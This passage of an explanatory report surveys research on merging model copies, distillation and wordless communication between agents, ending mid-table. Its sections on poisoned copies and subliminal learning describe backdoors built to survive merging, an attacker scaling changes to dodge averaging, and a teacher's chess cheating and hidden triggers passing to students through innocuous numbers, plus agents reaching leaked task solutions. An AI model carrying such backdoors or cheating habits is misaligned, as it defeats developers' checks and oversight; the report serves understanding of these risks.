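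The changes in real specialists can be nearly at right angles to each other. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the changes of five specialists in a middle layer of the network, using the cosine of the angle between each pair of changes. The cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Mathematics and science were the closest pair, with a cosine of only 0.02 in a model with four billion weights and 0.05 in one with eight billion. Every pair that involved instruction following or tool use had a cosine between about -0.002 and 0.002.

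If all 100 copies had learned the same thing, the average would keep it in full and cancel some of the random noise in each copy. Averaging therefore favours what the copies have in common, which is a serious drawback if they were sent out to learn different things.

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known ways to reduce conflicts between the changes. TIES discards each specialist's smallest changes, then chooses by vote whether to raise or lower each weight. If three specialists want to change a weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1, TIES averages only the two positive changes, which gives +0.35, while a plain average of all three would give +0.2. DARE drops a random part of each specialist's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of them and multiplies the rest by ten, two specialists will both change a given weight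 only 1% of the time.

These refinements seem to matter less in large models. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE gave results within about 2% of one another when used to merge eight specialists with 32 billion weights each. No rule can avoid the basic trade-off between preserving every change and keeping the weights close to where they started. If 100 unrelated changes all survive in full, the weights move ten times as far as one change would move them.

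All of this applies to models that started from the same weights. Networks that started from different random weights can do the same thing with their units in a different order. For example, one network might recognise cats with its first unit and dogs with its second, while another has them the other way round. Averaging the two would give a pair of units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs. A developer must first align the networks by matching units that do the same job and putting them in the same order. In a large network the match is only approximate, since some units may have no counterpart.

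Copies of one released model don't have this problem, because each unit mostly keeps the same function during further training. According to Horoi and colleagues, models that share a trained starting point tend to stay in the same "basin", a region of weights where the loss is low, so a model with weights between theirs also has a low loss. If the models have different architectures, their weights don't correspond, and a developer would normally use distillation instead.

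### How much of each skill survives

The most informative recent tests compare the merged model with the base model and with each specialist in its own subject. Wu and colleagues trained five specialists by reinforcement learning and merged them by task arithmetic with a scale of 0.6. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar experiment with a much larger model. The first three rows below come from Wu and colleagues' experiment, and the last column gives the merged model's gain over the base model as a share of the specialist's gain.

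| Weights | Test | Base | Specialist | Merged | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 53.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 160% |
| 4 billion | Use of tools (BFCL v3) | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 95% |
| 4 billion | Following instructions (IFBench) | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 57% |
| 375 billion | Following instructions (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 158% |
| 375 billion | Professional work (GDPval) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 104% |
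| 375 billion | Expert questions (HLE) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 89% |
| 375 billion | Banking tasks (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 65% |

These are good results for an operation that takes minutes. In the smaller experiment, the merged model averaged 63.7 over eight tests, compared with 63.9 for the five separate specialists. Its mathematics score rose because training in science and programming also helps with mathematics. Following instructions is more of a separate skill, so the other specialists' training didn't make up for what merging removed.

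The share of a weight change that remains is only a rough guide to how much of an isolated skill survives. At a scale of 0.6, close to 60% of the skill at following instructions survived, but tool use kept 95% with hardly any help from the other specialists.

The larger model did better at following instructions, possibly for reasons other than its size. For most of its weights, the team used a rule that averages a change only over the specialists that made it. If one specialist out of five changed a weight, the merged model keeps the full change, whereas a plain average would keep a fifth of it. The specialists had also stayed close to the base model. Their reinforcement learning took less than five days, and the main directions in the weight matrices that the team checked had typically turned by only 2 to 4 degrees.

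A merged model's average score can hide the loss of some answers that a specialist got right. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) proposes a stricter measure: the share of a specialist's correct answers that the merged model also gets right. Training the specialists to interfere less with one another raised this share in 20 of 25 comparisons. Merging can also remove almost all of one specialist's contribution. *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks* (2026) examined a method that keeps only the strongest directions in the combined change to the weights. In six of seven set-ups, one specialist supplied at least 64% of what remained, while another had almost no influence.

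Merging may hurt performance on long tasks more than on short answers, because small errors build up. In *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026), separate robot-control specialists succeeded 76.2% of the time on their own tasks. Models merged with the best existing method succeeded 62.8% of the time, and those merged with a new method designed for the purpose succeeded 74.1% of the time. But on a set of longer tasks, the merged models often made progress without finishing.

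Merged models also perform surprisingly similarly to a single model that learns everything together. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between two merged specialists and a model trained jointly on the same data, although its test could have missed a small one. In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), four merged specialists searched medical literature better than a model trained on all the data at once. In the five-specialist experiment, merging was slightly better than joint training at four billion weights and slightly worse at eight billion. But merging even two specialists can fail. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), combining the changes from training a seven-billion-weight model separately on mathematics and programming produced a model that was worse at mathematics than the mathematics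 specialist.

The number of specialists in these studies is small. Wang and colleagues built 10,866 merged models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, from up to nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, biology and programming. They found that the average loss follows

loss = floor + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, b is a small constant, and the floor and A depend mainly on the size of the model. Five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave about 90%.

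The paper's explanation of the curve implies that a merged model could reach its lowest loss and still lack most of what any one copy learned. With equal weighting, each added specialist makes the combined change less random, but the benefit shrinks as 1/k, where k is the number of specialists. The loss approaches that of a model made by adding the average of all the changes to the base model. If only one copy in a thousand has learned a skill, that average includes only a thousandth of the change that copy made to learn it.

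Larger models seem easier to merge, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues report that merging all nine specialists gave a loss of 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights. Larger models have a lower loss even without merging, so these figures don't measure how much merging hurt performance. Yadav and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024 by dividing each merged score by the specialist's own score. Their largest models, with 64 billion weights, kept the largest share of the specialists' performance, and more specialists could be merged at that size. On new kinds of task, merges of eight large specialists often did better than a model trained on all the subjects together.

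Several companies and laboratories have used merging in practice. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a model for businesses, describes merging specialists to combine their abilities. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate model made by merging three specialists. K2-Horizon's developers merged five, then trained the result on a further 330 billion tokens to fill the gaps before releasing it. This training raised its score on the banking tasks from 19.5 to 34.0, well above the specialist's 24.0. Merging can therefore give developers a good starting point for further training even when it loses part of a skill. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) notes that leading laboratories often train specialists and then combine them, but that merging their weights often gives worse results than it could.

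### Forgetting and poisoned copies

Specialists can suffer from catastrophic forgetting. The developers of the corporate model found that long training in one subject noticeably reduced a specialist's general ability, so they couldn't release any specialist on its own. Merging can undo some of this damage. In the experiment with five specialists, learning to follow instructions lowered the smaller model's tool-use score by 9.8 points, yet the merged model scored almost as well as the tools specialist. The merged models also did no worse than the base model on two tests unrelated to the training, factual recall and reasoning over long documents.

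Merging works only if the copies aren't overtrained. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that simple averaging carries noise from overtrained specialists into the merged model. The number of copies also matters. *SimMerge* (2026) found that as more specialists in other subjects are added, they can help the merged model less or even harm it.

A malicious copy is a greater danger. An attacker can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor designed to survive merging, so that one malicious copy compromises the whole merged model. *LoBAM* (2024) presents a version that takes less compute, because the attacker trains only a small adapter. The attacker may not need to see the other models or know the merging method, a case that *Mitigating the Backdoor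 Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) considers. Testing each copy before merging may not help, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets the trigger, as *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) explains.

*LoBAM* and the study of defences both tested attacks on image classifiers, so it's uncertain how well the attacks would work on a large language model. Averaging 100 copies offers some protection, because it reduces one copy's backdoor to 1% of its strength. An attacker could multiply the change by 100 to compensate, but a developer could look for unusually large changes. The rule that preserved rare skills in K2-Horizon would be more of a problem, because if it keeps at full strength a change that only one specialist made, it should also keep a backdoor that only one specialist has. Developers may therefore have to give up some rare knowledge to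 keep backdoors out.

They can also inspect contributions before using them. Anyone could help train the 72-billion-weight model, and *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) explains that the system paid participants according to an analysis of the weight changes they submitted. Judging a change is easier when everybody is learning to predict text, since a useful change lowers the loss. It would be much harder to tell whether a copy returning from a law firm had learned good legal judgement or a subtly bad habit.

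A company that merges only its own copies could still contaminate its model by accident. During K2-Horizon's training, an access token mistakenly let agents into private files containing the solutions to their tasks. A specialist that learned to look for answers there could have passed that habit to the merged model.

### Returning thousands of copies to a central model

These results support a modest version of Patel's central model. A company can train about five specialists for a few days, merge them in minutes and keep most of what they learned, especially if it trains the merged model a little more. Patel's version, with thousands of copies and months of separate work, would be harder, since Horoi and colleagues note that interference grows with the number of models and the length of their separate training. The largest merge of specialists that Wang and colleagues describe drew on 16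 subjects, and the 128 copies in the DiLoCo experiments synchronised every 30 steps.

The copies would also need to bring back things the base model didn't know. Much of the specialists' training in these experiments may have made them more reliable at tasks the base model could already do sometimes. When Wu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts at each competition math problem, the base model solved about as many problems as the merged models. There are exceptions, such as K2-Horizon's specialist in professional work. The share of tasks it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9% during training. But a copy that had learned a company's products, customers and unwritten rules would probably need larger and more specific changes to its weights, which are harder to merge.

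One remedy is to merge more often, before the copies drift far apart. If they synchronised every night, each merge would combine a day of learning, and the process would look more like DiLoCo. Rare knowledge would still be diluted, because each copy would have no more influence on a nightly average than on a yearly one.

Another approach is to keep the specialists separate inside a larger system. *Open-MOPD* (2026) lists several designs of this kind, including one that turns parts of each specialist into modules and sends each token to the most suitable ones. This avoids most of the dilution, but the system grows with every specialist added, and the knowledge in one module doesn't automatically improve the others.

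The company could also pool the copies' experience instead of merging their weights. The copies would send back records of their work, and the central model would train on all the records with ordinary gradient averaging, much as Cursor does with its users' sessions. In the five-specialist experiment, joint training used about 60% as much computing power as training the specialists separately. But some customers might refuse to share these records, even if they would share a weight change.

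This would take little compute for a thousand copies. If each filled a context of 131,072 tokens ten times a day, they would produce 1.3 billion tokens a day, or 0.4% of what K2-Horizon's developers used for its final training. A million copies would produce 1.3 trillion tokens a day and in less than twelve days would exceed the 15.1 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's first stage of training, so the central model would have to learn from a selection. Merging weights would save the most work at that scale, but nobody has yet shown that it works for even a hundred specialists.

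## How much knowledge distillation carries from one model to another

A company that can't merge its copies' weights can still train one model on another's output. This process, distillation, works between networks of different sizes and designs. It is also how specialist models would pass on what they learn to the "hive mind" that Beren Millidge suggested to Patel. How much the student learns depends mainly on what information it gets from the teacher and how similar the two models already are.

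### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The billing agent from earlier, about to name the likely source of a fault, gave 60% to "database", 30% to "network" and 10% to "server". Suppose it is now the teacher, and a student gives the same words 40%, 20% and 40%. The usual measure of the mismatch is

loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃ + …)

where the p's are the teacher's probabilities, the q's are the student's, and there is one term for each token in the vocabulary. Here the loss is 0.6 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 0.916 = 1.12. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be 0.90. It can't reach zero, because the teacher itself is unsure.

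A model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. Training pushes each score up or down by an amount proportional to p − q:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push towards the teacher's probabilities | Push towards "database" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| database | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| network | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| server | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

A student model trained only on the right answer, "database", learns to give "network" a lower probability, even though the teacher's probabilities make it a good second guess. Training on the teacher's full probabilities corrects this mistake in one step.

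Some developers divide all the scores by a "temperature", τ, before calculating the probabilities, and multiply the loss by τ² to keep the pushes about the same size. When τ is 2, the teacher's probabilities become 47%, 33% and 19%, so its less likely choices count for more. But Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, got the best students with τ at 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

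### Text, probabilities and graded attempts

A developer who can only read the teacher's answers has to train the student on that text. Each word is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so in principle the student could learn those probabilities from enough text. In practice the same context rarely comes up twice, so the student is trained on "database" without learning how likely "network" was. Training on the probabilities themselves avoids this, but the developer needs access to them.

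With either method, the student trains only on situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no examples of how to recover, and its errors build up over a long task.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student attempt a problem itself. The teacher then scores each token the student writes as ln p − ln q. In the example, "server" scores −1.39, while "database" and "network" each score +0.41. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the words that began the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

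Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the student one score per attempt, based on whether its answer was right. In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores every token, so an attempt of 4,000 tokens gets 4,000 scores. But the teacher can only score what the student writes, so this method is poor at teaching facts the student would never produce on its own.

### Results with reasoning models

Small models have learned a surprising amount of mathematics through distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion weights, distilled from the much larger R1, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Another model of the same size, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, did worse on every test. A distilled model with 14 billion weights scored 69.7%, but one with 7 billion scored only 55.5%.

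Those students learned from R1's text. Thinking Machines quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which compared two ways of continuing from that point:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from text | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own version of the experiment, Thinking Machines raised the score of a model with eight billion weights from 60% to 70%. It estimates that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation that training on more text would have needed. This estimate is rougher than the Qwen comparison because it extends a trend from 400,000 examples to two million.

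In an experiment more directly relevant to copies, the company improved a model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original model. The distillation took fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for the reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. If the other copies hadn't changed in the meantime, the developer could have just given them the improved file. Distillation becomes useful when the copies have learned something of their own that a new file would overwrite. A skill that one copy found through extensive trial and error could then spread to the others with perhaps 1 or 2% of the computation it took to find.

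### What limits the student

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights to find out when distillation is worthwhile. A teacher's size affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which they produced worse ones because the student could no longer imitate them closely.

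With enough data and computing power, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. When a developer wanted only one student and had no teacher yet, training the student directly gave better results than training a teacher first. Distillation saves computing power mainly when a teacher already exists or when many students will share it, which is usually the case at AI companies.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that a teacher can score higher than its student and still have nothing to teach it. They took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had improved through reinforcement learning, and distilled its earlier version into it. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. They then tried a teacher from the same family with seven billion weights, which scored slightly higher than the student, and the student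 fell to the same level. In both cases, the student copied the teacher's habits from before the reinforcement learning. In separate experiments, teachers that had received extra reinforcement learning produced much larger gains.

When a central model teaches its copies by distillation, a copy that has found a better way of working could lose it in the next round, even if the central model is better overall.

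A student model can still outperform its teacher, as Busbridge and colleagues saw in some of their runs. A plausible reason is that the student averages out the teacher's random mistakes. If a teacher gets one sum in ten wrong at random, a capable student may learn addition and ignore the errors. But if the teacher never carries the one, the student will learn the same mistake.

A student can also get ahead by learning from somewhere else. Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model on the company's internal documents, then used the original model as a teacher to restore what this had damaged:

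| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents mixed with ordinary chat | 36% | 79% |
| After distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

The final model knew far more about the company than its teacher did and followed instructions almost as well. It learned the new information from the documents, and distillation only restored its old skills.

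### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student, but the teacher has extra information in its context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's example of how to handle each request. The student saw only the request and wrote its own answer, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Over time the model learned to handle the requests without the examples.

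On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them with an example in its context, so the teacher, which sees the example, had a good deal to pass on. In another experiment, a single model learned three skills in sequence and kept each as it learned the next, whereas ordinary training on the experts' answers made it lose each skill once it started on the next. This is probably partly because the teacher is the same model and answers in much the same style. By one standard measure, the teacher's answers were about half as far from the original model's as those of a model trained directly on the examples.

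*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that a model learned a programming task with less damage to its other abilities than a common form of reinforcement learning caused. These methods could turn some of what a copy has in its context into a lasting change to its weights, which Patel thought notes could not do. But three skills are far less than a person learns in a year in an office, and most jobs don't come with an expert example for each request.

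### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can also pick up traits that appear nowhere in its training data. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenters tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away any answer that contains something other than properly formatted numbers.
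3. They train the student on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. When Nief and colleagues made wolves the favourite, the share of the student's answers that mentioned them rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the Qwen model's standard opening instruction, and to as much as 97.9% when they instead opened by telling the model it was ChatGPT.

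In the original experiments, this worked only if teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. According to the theory summarised in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), if a student starts close enough to its teacher, imitating the teacher on any data also makes it more like the teacher in other respects.

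Suppose a model has two weights. The numbers it writes depend on their sum, and its preference for cats depends only on the first. Training strengthens the teacher's preference for cats by raising its first weight by 0.2, which also raises the sum by 0.2. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to match its numbers will raise both weights by 0.1, and so acquire half of the teacher's added preference for cats from numbers alone. In a network arranged differently, the weights that affect the numbers might not affect the preference for cats.

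The toy model assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the cat-loving teacher only had a different instruction in its context. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in this case the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and that the student learns to reproduce the shift. Traits that the experimenters couldn't produce by adding such a shift directly also didn't transfer to the student.

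Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained the student through a low-rank adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. It also nearly vanished when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, with the wolf figure falling from 50.4% to 12.9%. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so an adapter isn't always necessary.

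Tang and colleagues also found that traits can transfer without a shared starting point, but much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, and among those the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students did so, with a median rise of only 0.8 points. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports a more striking case, in which the experimenters told a Qwen model that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its output. After training on 100,000 examples of that output, Google's Gemma ranked GPT as its own most likely identity.

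Skills, backdoors and a tendency to cheat can pass this way, as well as harmless preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. Another teacher had a backdoor that made it reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number lists replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. A third teacher cheated in every game of chess against a computer opponent it couldn't beat fairly. Its student, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

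The strength of these effects varied with the method. A harder skill, predicting the output of a small random network, transferred only when the student saw the teacher's probabilities. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless prompts to distill teachers that gave harmful advice. The students became harmful even under on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text it trains on, and more so than when they trained on the teacher's text.

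These effects are strongest between copies of one released model, because the copies share a starting point. Suppose a copy learns to cut corners in one workplace and then teaches the central model about invoices. The central model could pick up the habit even if a check of the invoices found no sign of it, so the developer would have to test the copy itself. This kind of transfer can also be useful. Askin and colleagues also found that a well-behaved teacher restored good behaviour in students that had lost it.

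### Distillation between companies

Distillation also lets competitors copy a model without access to its weights. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. According to their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly on data from GPT-4o, and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

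Training on billions of tokens of a rival's output could give a company's model much of the rival's skill at reasoning or programming, but only if that model was already strong. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, which would come to four billion tokens if each had 5,000. That is only about 0.03% of the 15.1 trillion tokens in the first stage of K2-Horizon's training.

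The agencies' account of DeepSeek also leaves some doubt about how much the original R1 depended on American models. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. At least the GPT-5 data must have gone into later versions.

Distillation isn't the only reason rivals catch up quickly. In early 2026, Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the best open models were about three to six months behind the best closed ones (*New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*). Longpre attributes the shrinking gap largely to progress late in development, such as further reinforcement learning, longer contexts and more thinking time, which rivals can repeat without training a new model from scratch. Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus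 4.6. A week would hardly have been long enough to borrow from Opus 4.6, and the article says there is no suggestion that GLM-5 did.

These gaps are short compared with most forecasts of a takeoff, which suggests that a leading company would have trouble keeping its methods and abilities to itself. But rivals can't distil a model that the company hasn't released, so an intelligence explosion inside one laboratory could leave them with only the last public model to learn from. The agencies also advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which would make even public models less useful to distil.

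### A model that trains its successor

If a model does better with more time to think, it can serve as a teacher for a version of itself that has less. The proposed loop works as follows:

1. A developer gives the model a set of hard problems and plenty of time, or lets many copies try each one.
2. The developer selects the best answers and trains the model to reach them more quickly.
3. The new model also gets plenty of time, solves harder problems than before, and becomes the next teacher.

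DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in much this way in 2017. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have picked alone, then trained the network to pick those moves without searching. Thinking Machines similarly describes reinforcement learning on language models as a long search for a good strategy, which distillation can then teach directly.

The rules of Go determine who won. Without such a check, training each model on the previous one's answers can reinforce mistakes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and the developer takes the majority answer from 101 independent attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and training the next model on those answers helps. But if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, so the next model learns the wrong answer with great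 confidence, and more thinking time won't correct it.

Giving the teacher correct answers can make the student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation on five reasoning models, giving the teacher the full solution to each mathematics problem. All five students got worse, and the smallest model's score on competition problems fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. A larger teacher without the solutions raised that model's score to 39.2%, but with the solutions, the larger teacher lowered it to 35.0%.

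The likely cause is that a teacher that has already been shown the solution doesn't need to express doubt. It gave low scores to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which reasoning models often write just before they catch a mistake, and the students learned to use them less. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to think, the students did as well as before or better, but with 32,000 or more they did no better and often worse. This is a particular problem for the loop, because each round depends on the model making good use of extra time. Showing the teacher only the final answers did less harm, so a better training method may avoid much of the problem.

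Long tasks pose another difficulty. Li and colleagues found that a teacher's scores become less reliable later in a student's attempt, which matters more for a month-long research project than for a short algebra problem. The DeepSeek team, whose results did much to popularise distillation, concluded that it was economical and effective, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

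## Whether models can communicate without words

Merging and distillation both change a model's weights. Copies could also share information while they work, by passing each other the numbers they compute internally instead of sentences. Patel expects this to end nearly all miscommunication inside an automated firm. Researchers have tried this method with small teams of small models. It usually saves a lot of time and often makes answers more accurate, but the receiving model can still fail to use the information or use it incorrectly.

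### What one model could send another

When a model reads a token, it looks up a list of numbers for that token and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. Researchers call the adjusted numbers activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token. Many of these experiments use Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion weights and 4,096 numbers in each token's list.

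Each layer also lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For every token, the layer computes a key, which the model matches against later tokens, and a value, which holds the information those tokens can receive. In "The invoice failed because it had no date", "it" should match the key of "invoice" closely, so the model adds much of the value of "invoice" to its activations for "it". The keys and values of past tokens don't change, so the software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache, which acts as the copy's working memory.

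Qwen3 8B has 36 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, this gives:

| What the sender passes on for one token | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | – | about 17 |
| Its activations after one layer | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Its keys and values in every layer | 73,728 | 1,179,648 |

*Beyond tokens* (Liu 2026), a survey of such methods, similarly gives 15 to 17 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a list of activations. But these figures exaggerate how much more a copy could learn from activations than from tokens. If an agent has read 40,000 tokens, its key-value cache takes up 5.9 gigabytes, while the tokens fit in 85 kilobytes. As with Hinton's weight changes, an identical copy could compute the cache from the tokens, so sending the cache saves computation but adds no information.

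A short written message loses information. If the billing agent from earlier writes "database", it leaves out the 30% probability it gave to "network". It could add "or possibly the network", but it can't do that for everything it noticed, and it has to generate each word in turn. The aim of communicating without words is to pass on as much as a transcript would, in less time than it takes to write a summary.

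### Copies with the same weights

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) used a simple game to test identical copies of a model, which can use each other's activations without translation. One copy of Llama 3.2 3B read that Alice was at the Acropolis, and the other had to say which country she was in. The researchers paused the second copy after layer 26, replaced its activations for the last token with the first copy's, and let it continue.

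The second copy got 78% of 100 such questions right, compared with 69% when the first copy wrote it a message and 84% when a single copy had all the text. In another game, about choosing an investment, it scored 90% instead of 74%. Ramesh and Li picked layer 26 partly because it did well in these same games, which probably inflates the results a little. They also note that identical copies with identical prompts have no information to exchange, since their activations are already the same.

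One list of activations may be enough to convey Alice's location, but longer material needs the key-value cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes teams in which each agent's keys and values are added to the next agent's, with their positions renumbered to form one sequence. According to *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026), these teams reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for teams that used text. When the experimenters inserted an extra instruction midway, agents that received the cache followed it 73.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for agents that received text, probably because the text often left the instruction out.

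Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, went further with a system called LatentMAS, in which most of the agents write nothing at all. In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and computes activations in its last layer.
2. Instead of picking a token, it converts these activations into a form its first layer can use and feeds them back in. It repeats this for up to 80 steps.
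3. It passes its whole key-value cache to the critic, which does the same and passes its own cache on to the refiner.
4. The solver receives the refiner's cache and writes the answer in words.

These are some of the results for the four-agent version:

| Test | Weights | Text | LatentMAS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 14 billion | 81.1% | 86.5% | 3.2 times |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 8 billion | 69.5% | 74.6% | 2.8 times |
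| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8 billion | 53.3% | 53.3% | 3.8 times |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 14 billion | 95.9% | 95.6% | 4.5 times |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4 billion | 89.8% | 88.2% | 5.3 times |

On average, this version was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than text and four times as fast. Zou and colleagues calculate that reasoning in activations could in theory be 377 times as efficient as text for the model with eight billion weights, but the measured gains are far smaller. Accuracy levelled off or fell after 40 to 80 steps of wordless reasoning.

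### Why it can help to send less

An agent that receives other agents' full caches still has to find the information it needs. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), three agents read different Wikipedia articles, 120,000 tokens in all, and a fourth had to answer a question that depended on several of the articles. When the three Qwen3 8B agents passed on their full caches, the fourth had too little room left in its context to write an answer on any of the tasks. A hundred such agents would pass on four million tokens, about four times Kimi K3's maximum context length.

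In the CacheBack method, the receiver first sends its question to each sender. The sender checks which parts of its material the question's tokens attend to most, and passes on only those. When senders passed on a quarter of their material, Qwen3 8B answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.7% when the agents wrote reports. The median time to an answer, with 50 tasks running at once, fell from 612 seconds to 192. Models from three other families gained between 7 and 21 points in accuracy. When Qwen's senders kept a sixteenth of the material, accuracy was 46% if they selected it using the right question and 23% if they used an unrelated one.

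Some of this success may have little to do with wordless communication. Rossi and colleagues found that they could make the messages 75 times smaller by sending the selected parts of the articles as ordinary tokens, which implies that these excerpts made up about 99% of each message. So the agents may have done better largely because they quoted their sources instead of summarising them, which they could also do in text that people can read.

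Patel expects separate tokens to provide useful compression, which he compares to leaders making people keep things simple. He adds that the tokens needn't belong to a human language. The CacheBack results support him on compression, but Qwen's accuracy on long documents fell when the selection became too strict, and the agents' written reports worked less well as compression than selected excerpts did. *KVMARK* (2026) mentions another method that keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions in a cache.

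### Whether the receiver uses the message

A team can improve after exchanging activations even if the receiver learns little from them. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS by replacing each message with one that the sender had produced for a different question. The substitute can't say anything about the question at hand, so any benefit that remains must have another cause. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no message at all:

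| Test | Weights | Real message | Message about another question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
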